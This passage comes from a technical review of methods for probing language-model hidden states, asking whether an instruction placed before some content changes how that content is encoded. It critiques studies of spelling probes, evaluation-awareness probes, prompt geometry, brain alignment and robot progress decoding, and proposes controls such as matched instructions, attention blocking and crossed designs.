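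This doesn't work when the relevant feature is itself the answer. In the earlier review example, only the question about sentiment requires the model to produce the sentiment. A sentiment probe at the answer position should therefore do better after that question even if the review's encoding is unchanged, so its accuracy there can't show whether the question changed how the model encodes the review or only what it is about to answer.

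Tillman and Mossing's results show how much task-related processing can happen after the passage. Naming the monitoring task both before and after the passage improved their last-token probes. Naming it only afterwards helped almost as much, even though the passage's hidden states couldn't reflect a task named later.

### Stored letters and requested letters

Acharya and colleagues tried to measure stored and requested information separately. They tested 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 11 tasks about the letters in English words. They put each word in a question such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is' and in a neutral sentence with no question.

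The researchers probed the word's own tokens in the neutral sentence to measure what the model stores about the word without being asked. They also probed the last token of each prompt to measure what information was available there with and without the question. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, and the researchers chose the layer for each test group using the other groups.

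They also calculated a word-only floor, the best accuracy achievable from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. For example, knowing which letters are in "cat" narrows its last letter to three options. The floor for the last letter was 54.7%, far above the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter.

These are the average results without worked examples in the prompt, in percentage points above the floor:

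| Property | Word's own tokens | Last token, no question | Answer position, with question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 50.8 | 43.6 | 53.7 |
| Last letter | 31.4 | 11.5 | 35.6 |
| Most frequent letter | 16.5 | 8.4 | 28.3 |
| Word length | 0.3 | 2.9 | 19.3 |

All 16 models stored the three letter properties above the floor. Much of this signal was already in the token embedding, the vector a token has before any layer processes it. The embedding held 73% of the signal for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and just over half for the first letter. This fits *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), where probes on the embeddings of three models identified a token's first letter with over 80% accuracy but did worse on later letters.

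The best way to probe a word's tokens depended on the property being read. The last token was better for the word's last letter (31.4 points, against 17.7 for the mean over the word), while the mean was better for the first letter and the most frequent letter. Word length was barely readable from the word's tokens, but became readable at the answer position when the model was asked for it.

The question's effect at the answer position grew with model size. For the last letter, the difference between the question and the neutral sentence increased by 12.6 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. For three other letter tasks, it increased by 9.4 to 19.2 points. The effect grew only in later layers. The first quarter of the network had a signal of similar size in every model, perhaps because attention had carried the spelling to the next few tokens.

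The information stored in the word's own tokens did not grow reliably with model size. For the last letter, the answer position was therefore worse than the word's tokens in the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (25.7 points against 30.7), but better in the much larger phi-4 (43.4 against 34.4). The letter is easier to read at the answer position than at the word in the larger models, but the experiment doesn't show whether they compute it again, combine information from several tokens, or only convert it into a form that suits a linear probe.

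Using the word-only floor as the baseline changed some of the conclusions. With three worked examples in the prompt, removing the question left no last-letter signal above that floor, although half of the signal seemed to remain when the baseline was the most common answer. In the original letter-counting task, only 2 of the 16 models beat the floor, partly because a word with three copies of a letter is usually long, so its length helps to predict the count.

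### Probing one property while asking about another

The effect of the question might have come from any request for an answer. To test this, Acharya and colleagues probed one property while asking about a different one. They also used the prompt 'Consider the word "cat". The answer is', which leads up to an answer without naming a property. The total effect of the question then splits into three parts:

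(matching question − neutral) = (awaiting an answer − neutral) + (other question − awaiting an answer) + (matching question − other question).

The other question always had a different type of answer (a number instead of a letter, or the reverse), so its answer could never match the probed property.

| Property | Total effect | Awaiting an answer | Any letter question | Matching question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
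| Last letter | 24.1 points | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Word length | 29.6 points | 28% | 25% | 47% |
| Most frequent letter | 22.8 points | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| First letter | 13.7 points | 47% | 32% | 21% |

For the last letter, about 17 of the 24 points appeared only when the question asked for the last letter. The effect was much less specific for the most frequent letter. The totals exclude cases in which the question added less than five points, so they describe cases with a clear effect, not the average over all models.

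The 70% figure is good evidence that the signal depends on the question, but weaker evidence about relevance, because the last letter is the answer only to the matching question. A model that processed the word identically under both questions and then computed its answer would also produce a large specific effect.

Acharya and colleagues looked for a connection with the answer by restricting the probe, at the final layer, to the directions that the model uses to choose between the possible answers. With three worked examples, accuracy was 12 points higher than with random directions, but only 1.7 points higher than with the directions in which the hidden states varied most. The answer directions were therefore informative, but not unusually so. The test did not cover earlier layers.

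A better test would make the last letter necessary without making it the answer. For example, the question could be 'Does the last letter of the word "cat" come before M in the alphabet?' The answer is "no" for both "cat" and "bus", so a probe that distinguishes T from S among such words can't rely on the answer. The comparison would be an unrelated question whose answer is also "no" for both words. The last letter would then be relevant but not reported, like the squares in the human experiment.

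The study has other limits. Its probes are linear, and it has no control with random labels. No word was used in both training and testing, but the same token, such as a word ending, could occur in both. A probe could therefore learn which letter goes with which token, which might inflate the share in the embedding. The answer position in the question prompt is closer to the word than the end of the neutral sentence is. This could increase the question's effect in early layers, but the distance is the same in every model, so it can't explain why the effect grows with model size. The 16 models are related, and their differences in size are mixed up with differences in family and training. Changing the words before "cat" shifted what could be read from its tokens by up to about 5 points, and a follow-up found that putting the question there had no more effect than an arbitrary change.

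### Reading the token you intended

An early version of the study also probed the wrong token in some models. To find each prompt's last token, the code counted the non-padding tokens and subtracted one, since programs number positions from zero. This works only when the padding is on the right.

Suppose a prompt has 14 real tokens and the software pads it to 20. With padding on the right, the real tokens occupy positions 0 to 13, and the code correctly chooses 13. With padding on the left, they occupy positions 6 to 19, but the code still chooses 13, which is now the eighth real token, six places before the last.

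In that version, Gemma-2-9B, which pads on the left, seemed to name the first letter of a word correctly only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers ran prompts one at a time and let the model write its answer, it was right every time. The error grew as they added worked examples, because longer prompts came with more padding. It could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the examples. Printing the text of the probed token for a few prompts in each condition would catch this kind of mistake before any training.

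## Separating relevance from other effects of an earlier instruction

When the instruction comes before the content, the content's hidden states can reflect it. But as the toy model showed, any change to the earlier text can change those states, whether or not it changes which content is relevant. An experimenter who finds a difference between instruction-first prompts still has to show that relevance caused it.

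Earlier text can have large effects on a model's representations of what follows, even when it doesn't state a task. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) examines systems that store a passage's keys and values and reuse them in other prompts. Keys and values computed without the preceding passages had a median relative difference of 34% to 45% from the correct ones. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* compared the hidden states of image patches with those for the image alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.91 when only a general system message came before the image and 0.86 when the question did too, so much of the change occurred without any question.

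Some kinds of prefix have more effect than others. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, put 20 system prompts before the same 100 queries. A linear classifier identified which of five categories a prompt belonged to from the change in hidden states, with 97.8% accuracy (chance was 21%). The same prompts recurred with every query, so the classifier may have recognised individual prompts rather than their categories. Usama and Chang also measured how far each prompt altered the pattern of similarities among tokens. Persona prompts clearly altered this pattern in 50.3% of layers, formatting prompts in 44.5%, safety prompts in 7.3% and minimal prompts in 4.9%. This measure ignores any vector that a prefix adds equally to every token, so a classifier can detect a prefix's effect even where the measure shows almost no change.

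### A question compared with a trivial change of words

Acharya and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of spelling. Their probes identified a word's last letter from the word's own tokens 6.2 percentage points more accurately when the word appeared in a question about its last letter than when it appeared in a neutral sentence. The increase appeared in all 16 models and could easily have been mistaken for an effect of relevance.

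The two prompts also began with different words, so the researchers ran a follow-up with three prompts and wrote down their criteria beforehand:

| Prompt | Text | Words before "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Question-first | The last letter of the word "cat" is | The last letter of the word |
| Word-first | In the word "cat", the last letter is | In the word |
| Neutral | The word "cat" appears in this sentence. | The word |

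In the word-first prompt, the question cannot affect the tokens of "cat" because it comes after them. If relevance caused the increase, the question-first prompt should do better than the word-first prompt, and the word-first prompt should match the neutral one. The researchers required the question-first prompt to do better in at least 12 of 16 models, with *p* below 0.05, and the average difference between the word-first and neutral prompts to be less than 2 points in either direction. They applied these criteria to the last letter and the most frequent letter, probing the word's last token.

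The test failed. For the last letter, the question-first prompt beat the word-first prompt by 2.1 points and did better in only 11 models (*p* = 0.21). Changing "The word" to "In the word" added 4.1 points. Together these make up the original 6.2 points, so about two thirds of the apparent effect of the question came from a wording change that contained no question.

The full results are more mixed:

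| Property | Probed tokens | Question-first minus word-first | Models with an increase | Word-first minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | Last token | +2.1 points | 11 of 16 | +4.1 points |
| Last letter | Mean over the word | +3.9 | 15 of 16 | +5.1 |
| Most frequent letter | Last token | +1.9 | 15 of 16 | +2.0 |
| Most frequent letter | Mean over the word | +1.3 | 11 of 16 | +1.5 |
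| Word length | Last token | +8.9 | 16 of 16 | +6.3 |
| Word length | Mean over the word | +7.7 | 16 of 16 | +7.8 |

The most frequent letter passed the first criterion and narrowly failed the second. Its advantage was less consistent when read from the mean over the word, although that was the better way to read this property in the main experiment. For the last letter, the mean gave the more consistent advantage. Choosing the row with the better result for each property after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of setting criteria in advance.

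Word length is the best candidate for a real effect of relevance. Its increase in accuracy was the largest and appeared in every model. The word's own tokens also barely encode length by default, which leaves more room for relevance to raise accuracy. But the phrase "In the word" alone raised accuracy by 6.3 to 7.8 points, and the criteria did not cover word length.

Acharya and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a question adds nothing measurable beyond an arbitrary change of prefix, because some rows show consistent increases. "In the word" may also not be arbitrary, because writers often use it before a remark about spelling, and a model could have learned to expect one. A prefix such as "She wrote the word" would be a better control. But the three prefixes for the last letter have two, three and six words, so the steady increase could simply reflect more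 preceding text. The safest conclusion is that these prompts can't separate a relevance effect of a few points from a prefix effect of the same size.

### Thirty-six versions of one contrast

The word-order test compared only a few prefixes. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied the wording systematically in research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure this by averaging hidden states separately over prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtracting one average from the other. They score the resulting direction by how well it separates new test prompts from real requests.

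Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. In one test description, human supervisors were watching the session. In one description of ordinary use, the model was in the middle of a job for a user. The task text that followed was identical down to the byte.

When Noël built a direction twice from the same pair of descriptions, using different tasks each time, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. Of the variation in the directions, 27.3% was common to all pairs, 39.9% was specific to the description of the test, and 31.5% was specific to the description of ordinary use.

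These averages covered the whole prompt, including the tokens of the descriptions, which naturally differ. However, the similarity between pairs was just as low, at 0.35, when Noël used only the last token. Neither measurement isolates the content tokens, so 68° is not a reliable estimate of the prefix's effect on content.

The conclusions about models also depended on the wording. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 pairs of descriptions and negative for 15. With the same description of a test, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Consistent differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores.

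To work out how to improve such a comparison, Noël used a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects stable differences between them:

*E* = *M* / ( *M* + *W*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*) ).

Here *M* is the variance between models, *W* measures how much the differences between models depend on the wording, *I* measures how much they depend on the test items, and *R* is the remaining error. The number of wordings is *k* and the number of item sets is *n*. Adding items shrinks *I*/*n* but not *W*/*k*, and *W* was 13.4 times as large as *I*. With one wording, *E* was 0.018, and unlimited items would have raised it only to 0.021, compared with 0.541 for unlimited wordings.

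The usual target for the coefficient is 0.80. Reaching it would take about nine wordings if models really differed as much as published scores suggest. In an analysis that treats the two halves of each pair separately, it would take 56 descriptions of the test. These figures are based on four related models. In two other families the coefficient was also well below 0.80, but it varied a lot, with an overall range of 0.012 to 0.263.

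Suppose an experimenter compares "find the fruit" with "find the vehicle" on 10,000 lists. The difference may be almost the same on another 10,000 lists, as Noël's directions were on new tasks, but still depend mostly on those two instructions. Reproducing it on more lists would show that this pair has a stable effect, but the experimenter would need to test other pairs of instructions to find out whether relevance has one.

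### Probes that detect the format

Differences in format can also mislead a probe. Many prompts in tests are multiple-choice questions, while ordinary requests are conversational, so a probe for evaluation awareness might only detect the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by crossing purpose with format. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

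| Training data | Tests, exam format | Tests, conversational | User requests, conversational | User requests, exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-format tests and conversational requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it classified prompts by format when format and purpose conflicted. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. Training on all four groups corrected the errors, but this does not prove that the second probe detected purpose. It could have learned to recognise the sources, because all the conversational tests were opening lines from one dialogue benchmark and all the user requests came from one collection of chats.

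Removing a confound afterwards is harder than designing the experiment to avoid it. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, found that a probe could distinguish three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, when they removed everything in the hidden states that they could predict from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing what the dataset predicted also removed what distinguished the types, and the drop was almost inevitable. The design could not separate reasoning from source, so the result leaves open whether the model represents the type of reasoning.

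A relevance contrast keeps the content identical, but the instructions can still introduce differences of this kind. For example, "Is this review positive?" requires a yes or no, while "How many sentences does this review have?" requires a number. If the model encodes the required answer type while processing the review, its hidden states will differ between the two instructions even if it processes sentiment the same way.

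### Controls for an instruction-first contrast

The first improvement is to compare two questions about different features of the same content, instead of comparing a question with a neutral sentence. A neutral sentence does not ask for anything, may not lead the model to expect an answer, and probably makes the whole content less important. Two questions do not differ from each other in these ways. They should also ask for the same type of answer.

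The instructions should then have the same number of tokens and end with the same token, so that the content starts at the same position and follows the same text. In Noël's project, a change in how a file stored its line breaks altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. The instructions can also use the same words, as in "Find the fruit, not the vehicle" and "Find the vehicle, not the fruit", so that the mere mention of fruit can't explain a difference between them. The order in which they mention the two categories still could, so it helps to add versions such as "Ignore the vehicle and find the fruit". Mentioning both categories may understate the effect of relevance, because a model that has to ignore vehicles may still need to identify them.

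Each instruction needs several paraphrases. It is best to train probes on some and test them on others, and to report results for each paraphrase as well as the average. Noël's figure of about nine wordings is a reasonable starting point, but it was for ranking models, and a contrast within one model may need more or fewer.

The test should also use content that the probe has never seen. Every list appears under both instructions, so a random split would often put one version in the training data and the other in the test data. In early work by Acharya and colleagues with only about 100 words, a probe for the most frequent letter scored 100% when the same words could appear in training and testing, and 35.8% when they could not. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 30.9%. With a vocabulary of 6,000 words, the probe reached 84.5% on unseen words, so the early test with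 shared words had overstated what the model encoded, and the one with unseen words had understated it.

A further check is to randomly swap the two condition labels within each item. In one published data set that Noël reanalysed, directions built from shuffled labels still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A meaningless direction can score well by chance when the best of many layers is chosen, so the shuffled version has to go through the same layer selection as the real one.

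When both instructions come after the content, the contrast between them must be zero, so these prompts can be used to check the analysis. If the measured difference is two points, something other than the model produced it, perhaps random variation in probe training, and a two-point difference with the instruction first means little. However, the instruction-last prompts are not a suitable baseline for a single instruction-first prompt, because the text before the content differs between the two orders. The word-order test exposed the same problem.

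Finally, the experimenter can leave the instruction in place and block the content's attention to it. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, the experimenter adds minus infinity to the score for each chosen pair of tokens. This makes the weight zero, so the content tokens receive nothing directly from the instruction, and every token keeps its position. The block has to apply in all layers. It also has to stop any tokens between the instruction and the content, such as "Here is a list:", from attending to the instruction, because they could otherwise pass it on. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed the hidden states of a span of text and found that blocking all attention from later tokens to that span exactly removed the disturbance from the later tokens.

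If the block is complete and the instructions have the same length, the content states should again be identical in both conditions. That would confirm how the difference reached the content, but it wouldn't isolate relevance, because the block also removes every other effect of the instruction on the content. The block is more useful for testing whether the difference affects the model's answers. The answer position can still attend to the instruction, so the model still has access to the task. If its answers become less accurate, it may have been relying on content states that reflected the instruction.

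Blocking attention to the instruction can also disrupt the model's other computations. If a content token gave 40% of its attention to the instruction, its weights on all other tokens grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so that they still sum to one. This may partly explain why, in Ok and Lee's experiments, a similar block lowered accuracy more than moving the passage to the end did. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* controlled for this by blocking random spans as long as the question, which changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

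### Crossing two features with two instructions

Two well-matched instructions can still differ in their general effect. One might make the model process its input more thoroughly, so that every feature becomes easier to detect. Probing a second feature can reveal this difference.

Suppose the content is a set of product reviews. Feature F is whether the review is positive, and feature G is whether it mentions delivery. All four combinations are equally common, so neither feature predicts the other. One instruction asks about F and the other about G, both as yes/no questions. The experimenter trains probes for both features on the review's tokens under each instruction. The accuracies below are invented:

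| Case | Instruction | Probe for F | Probe for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about F | 89% | 74% |
| 1 | Asks about G | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Asks about F | 89% | 79% |
| 2 | Asks about G | 80% | 70% |

In both cases, asking about F makes F 9 points easier to read. An experimenter who probed only F would reach the same conclusion each time. But in case 2, asking about F also makes G 9 points easier to read, so the effect does not depend on which feature is relevant.

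The interaction separates the two cases. Let *A*(F, G) be the accuracy of the probe for G when the instruction asks about F, and so on. Then

interaction = [ *A*(F, F) − *A*(G, F) ] − [ *A*(F, G) − *A*(G, G) ].

This is (89 − 80) − (74 − 75) = 10 points in case 1 and (89 − 80) − (79 − 70) = 0 points in case 2.

Suppose that asking about F instead of G adds *s* points to the accuracy of both probes, and that a feature gains *r* points when it is relevant. The first bracket is then *s* + *r*(F) and the second is *s* − *r*(G). Subtracting the second from the first removes *s* and leaves *r*(F) + *r*(G). If relevance helps both features equally, the effect in case 1 is 5 points per feature, and the general shift is the average of the two brackets, (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points. If the features gain different amounts, the interaction gives the sum of the gains but not the size of each.

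The calculation assumes that the general shift is the same size for both probes, but this assumption often fails when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose one instruction doubles the odds of a correct prediction for both features. A probe at 90% accuracy rises to 94.7%, while a probe at 60% rises to 75%. These gains differ by more than 10 percentage points, although relevance played no part. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the interaction is correctly zero. Acharya and colleagues had a related problem when they measured the gap between what probes could read and what models answered. For the last letter, the gap seemed to shrink strongly as models grew (a correlation of −0.81), but in log-odds the correlation was only −0.31 and no longer significant.

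Testing the interaction itself is also important, because finding a significant effect for F and none for G doesn't show that the two effects differ. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* tested whether blocking the answer position's attention to the question had a different effect in each order, and found a difference of 6.0 points (*p* ≈ 0.006).

The crossed design cannot rule out an effect of feature-specific vocabulary. For example, the word "positive" in an instruction might make similar words in the review more prominent, whatever the task. Instructions that mention both features but ask about only one, like the fruit and vehicle pair above, address this problem. The word-order study had nearly all the data needed to separate relevance from other effects. It probed each property after a question about that property, but its follow-up did not report how readable the last letter was after a question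 about word length.

### Why a probe can fail under the other instruction

So far, each condition has had its own probe. A probe trained under the first instruction and tested under the second can become less accurate even if no information has been lost, so a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model encodes the feature less clearly.

The simplest cause of a drop in probe accuracy is a shift in the hidden state. Suppose that under instruction F, one number in the hidden state is 3 for positive reviews and 1 for negative ones, so the probe uses a threshold of 2. If instruction G adds 2 to that number for every review, the values become 5 and 3. The old probe now calls every review positive and is right half the time. A new threshold of 4 would classify every review correctly.

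The direction that separates the classes can also rotate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives a rule for how much separation a probe then keeps. If the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the right direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For example, if the class centres are four standard deviations apart, a probe along the right direction is 97.7% accurate. Along a probe at 60° to it, the separation is two standard deviations, and accuracy is only 84.1% even with the best threshold. Real clouds are not round, and the probes in the paper kept more separation than the angles predicted.

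A prompt can even reverse the direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell factually correct answers from incorrect ones. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it some examples of reversed answers, the correct answers fell on the probe's "incorrect" side. In a complete reversal, a 95% accurate probe would score 5%, and swapping its two labels would restore its accuracy. Training on prompts with and without the opposite-day instruction produced a direction that was robust to that instruction. In some other conversations, this direction still reversed for questions about the topic under discussion but stayed fairly stable for general facts.

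Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, compared separate, shared and transferred probes for predicting how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no" while it was writing its response. Predictions from probes trained and tested on the same version of the prompt had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 with the true value, and a single probe trained on three versions together also worked well. When they left the reworded version out of training, the correlation on that version fell to about 0.38 to 0.44. The information was still present in the reworded version, but a probe had to be trained on examples of the new wording to recover it well.

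For a relevance contrast, it is therefore worth training one probe per instruction, with equal amounts of data, and another on both instructions together. Comparing the separate probes' performance shows whether the feature is equally easy to read in each condition. Testing each in the other condition shows whether the model encodes the feature in the same way. If the separate probes do equally well but fail to transfer, the encoding has changed without becoming less readable.

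That change may still have nothing to do with relevance. The study of distilled models compared the rotation of a direction for unsafe requests with the rotation of directions for arbitrary groupings of the same prompts, and found that most turned by similar amounts. Paraphrases can provide the same comparison. If the direction for sentiment turns by 30° between the two instructions and by 28° between two paraphrases of one instruction, then almost any change of wording would have turned it about as far.

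## Judging published relevance contrasts

A paper may describe its result in the abstract as a change in how a model represents some content, but give the prompt template in one appendix and name the probed token in another. A reader has to combine these details before deciding what the result shows.

### Five questions for a paper

1. Where is the instruction? Look for the first mention of the task anywhere in the prompt, including a system message, because a sentence that only hints at the task can already affect the content.
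2. Which tokens can attend to which? This matters most for models that accept images or control robots, which may not use causal attention throughout.
3. Which tokens do the researchers read or patch? Phrases such as "final token", "mean-pooled" and "generated tokens" usually appear in the methods section or an appendix.
4. What do the researchers claim? "The instruction changes the state from which the model answers" is a weaker claim than "the instruction changes how the model encodes the text", and the claim that relevance causes the change is stronger still.
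5. Which control would expose a prefix effect or an answer effect, and did the researchers run it?

The answers can reveal four different faults:

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Empty contrast | The measured tokens could not receive the instruction, so the difference had to be zero. | Read other tokens or change the order. |
| Answer effect | The states differ because the model is about to write, or has written, different words. | Match the answers. |
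| Prefix effect | The content's states differ because the earlier words differ, whatever their relevance. | Add paraphrases and other prefixes. |
| Overbroad description | The measurement is sound, but the claim covers tokens that nobody measured. | Narrow the claim. |

The strict error is to compare content tokens that come before the instruction in a causal model and treat the result as evidence about relevance. Judging by the methods they describe, none of the seven papers discussed below makes this error. The closest is one arm of the planted-flag experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues, who swapped item states that came before the instruction, so the instruction could not have changed them. Their conclusion rests on the other arm, in which the instruction came first.

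Seven papers are too few to show how common the error is. Five compare states under different tasks, and all five read late tokens, generated text or averages that include the instruction, where a difference is always possible. Anyone who suspects an empty contrast in another paper should find the exact template in the released code and run the equality check on one pair of prompts before claiming the contrast is empty.

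### The geometry of prompting

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) asked what kind of mathematical transformation changing the prompt produces. They gave models the same stories or images with two questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They used three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

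| Dataset | Items | Features the questions ask about |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 stories | Eight emotions, eight topics |
| WritingStyle | 1,440 passages | Six styles, four topics |
| Number | 1,247 short texts | Properties of the numbers in the text, such as being prime |
| EmoSet | 1,600 images | Eight emotions, four kinds of subject |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 images | Seven styles, four scenes |
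| COCO | 1,000 photographs | Whether there are people, and how many |

For each pair of questions and each layer, they fitted a single map from the states under question A to those under question B. They tried five classes of map, each more flexible than the last. In the formulas, *x* is a state under question A.

| Class | Map | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | *x* + *b* | Shifts every state by the same vector |
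| Rigid, uniform scaling | *b* + *c*(*x* − *a*)*Q* | Rotates or reflects the whole set and resizes it |
| Rigid, axis scaling | *b* + (*x* − *a*)*QD* | Stretches each axis by its own factor |
| Affine | *b* + (*x* − *a*)*M* | Mixes the dimensions in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | *b* + *g*(*x* − *a*) | Uses a small neural network, *g* |

They scored each class on new stories or images by the share of the original difference it removed:

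*R*²(*k*) = ( RSS(0) − RSS(*k*) ) / RSS(0).

RSS(0) is the total squared difference between the states under the two questions, and RSS(*k*) is what remains after applying a map of class *k*. Translation accounted for the largest share of the difference. Moving to affine maps gave the largest further reduction, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map added the least.

The researchers also compared the distances between states with the distances the task would suggest. For a counting question, a photograph of two people should be closer to one of three people than to one of ten. Under question B, the states matched the structure of question B's task increasingly well in deeper layers. A translation cannot produce this structure because (*x* + *b*) − (*y* + *b*) = *x* − *y*, which leaves every distance unchanged. Affine maps were the first class to nearly recover the structure, and nonlinear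 maps did slightly better.

Finally, they ran the model with question A, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model write up to 50 tokens. They used a keyword check to record whether the output addressed question B and whether its answer was right. Translation moved the output substantially towards question B, and each more flexible class of map moved it closer.

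Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that a prompt acts as an affine transformation of "the representation of the content following the prompt". This claims more than they measured, because they did not read or patch any story or image tokens. Results from the last token alone cannot show whether the model encoded the story differently or only selected different information from it.

The order of the prompt also needs checking. The template for OPT puts the question first, then the text, then "Answer:". For the other models, the implementation appendix gives the software that formats the prompt but not the order. The image may come before the question, as in the LLaVA experiments described earlier. The contrast can still be informative in either order, because the researchers read the last token, which comes after both the question and the content.

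An answer effect is a serious alternative explanation for the geometry, because the labels that define the task's structure are also the correct answers. Under the emotion question, the model uses its activations at the last token to predict a word such as "joy", so joyful stories should cluster there even if the question didn't change how the model encoded them.

The best defence is that the last token is the right place to study how a prompt steers behaviour, which is what the title promises. The results also support two more specific claims:

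- The emotion of a story reaches the last token even when the question is about its topic. A fixed map cannot create information about a new story. If it recovers the emotional clusters from the states under the topic question, those states must already have contained the emotion. Topic cannot stand in for it, because every emotion occurs equally often with every topic.
- Part of the prompt's effect may work like a switch. A translation adds the same vector for every story, so it cannot supply each story's emotion. If it makes the model name the right emotion more often, and not just mention emotions, the model must be getting the emotion from the existing state or from the story.

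The yes/no questions in the same datasets could control for the answer effect. When the question is "Does this text express joy?", sad, angry and fearful stories all have the answer "no". The researchers could test whether these three emotions are easier to tell apart after this question than after "Is this about a career?", using only stories for which both answers are "no". To support the claim about content, they would have to repeat the analysis on the story's own tokens, with the question placed before the story, and compare the result with the effect of rewording the question.

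### Instructions and brain activity

Two studies used instructions to test which kinds of model state best predict activity in different parts of the human brain. *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)* (Oota, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) used photographs, and *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (Oota, Pahwa and colleagues, 2025) used films.

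| | Photographs | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | Four people, 10,000 photographs each | Four people, four films |
| Instruction-tuned models | Three | Six for video, two for audio |
| Instructions | Ten | 13 for video, five for audio |

The researchers gave the models the same photographs or clips with each instruction, then used linear regression to predict the brain activity from each model's hidden states. They measured brain alignment as the correlation between predicted and actual activity on new material, divided by an estimate of how well one person's activity can be predicted from other people's.

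In the photograph study, the captioning instruction gave the best predictions for areas that respond to bodies, faces and places, while questions about colours, food and animals gave better predictions for early visual areas. In the film study, instruction-tuned video models had about 15% higher alignment than multimodal models without such tuning. Oota and colleagues don't attribute this gap to instruction tuning, because the models also differ in size, design and training data. They rely instead on two comparisons within a model family, in which the tuned version did better at every layer.

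Both studies averaged the hidden states over the tokens that the model generated. These states can therefore differ between instructions, but the generated words differ too. "How many animals are there in the image?" might produce a single number, while "Generate some text to describe the image" might produce a sentence about a man on a horse. States averaged over that sentence could predict a body-selective area better simply because it mentions a man, in which case the instruction would affect the result through the words of the answer.

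In the film study, Oota and colleagues tested a different alternative, that the hidden states merely reflect the wording of the instruction. They correlated the similarity between the 13 video instructions with the similarity between the hidden states those instructions produced. The correlation was 0.78 for a pretrained version of Qwen-2.5-VL and 0.14 for its instruction-tuned version. They interpret the lower figure as consistent with states organised by task.

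The low correlation is evidence against a simple echo of the instruction in the tuned model, but not against an answer effect, because two similarly worded instructions can produce very different answers. Repeating the comparison with the generated answers in place of the instructions would test for an answer effect.

The researchers could also add a text embedding of each answer to the regression and test whether the hidden states still improve the predictions. The most direct control would be to supply the same answer, such as "A man is riding a horse", after every instruction and average over that answer.

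In defence of the photograph study, its abstract states plainly that it uses embeddings of the models' text output. For predicting brain activity, it may not matter whether the useful information comes from the answer. Oota and colleagues also report that most of the variance they could explain was common to captioning and other instructions. For two instructions A and B, the standard calculation is

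shared variance = *R*²(A) + *R*²(B) − *R*²(A and B together).

If A explains 20% of the variance, B explains 18% and both together explain 22%, then 16 percentage points are shared, 4 are unique to A and 2 are unique to B. A large shared part limits how much any effect of the instruction can explain, whether or not that effect works through the answer.

Neither study varied relevance for the people in the scanner, who watched the same films or photographs regardless of the instruction given to the model. A match between sound-event instructions and auditory cortex, for example, therefore shows which model states help predict activity in that area, but not how a task changes human perception.

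### A robot model's estimate of progress

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, the robot's physical state and a written instruction, and outputs movements. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one such model, π0.5, to predict how much of a task remained. At time *t* in a successful demonstration of length *T*, the target was 1 − *t*/*T*, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end.

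The researchers averaged the hidden states over tokens before training the probe. At layer 0, the probe predicted progress with an *R*² of 0.95. Its output barely changed when they altered only the object named in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", while the images still showed the robot moving the pear.

This is a relevance contrast on images, and what it can show depends on the attention pattern. The paper does not state whether image tokens can attend to the instruction. If they cannot, the contrast is empty at those tokens, and averaging them with other tokens can hide this.

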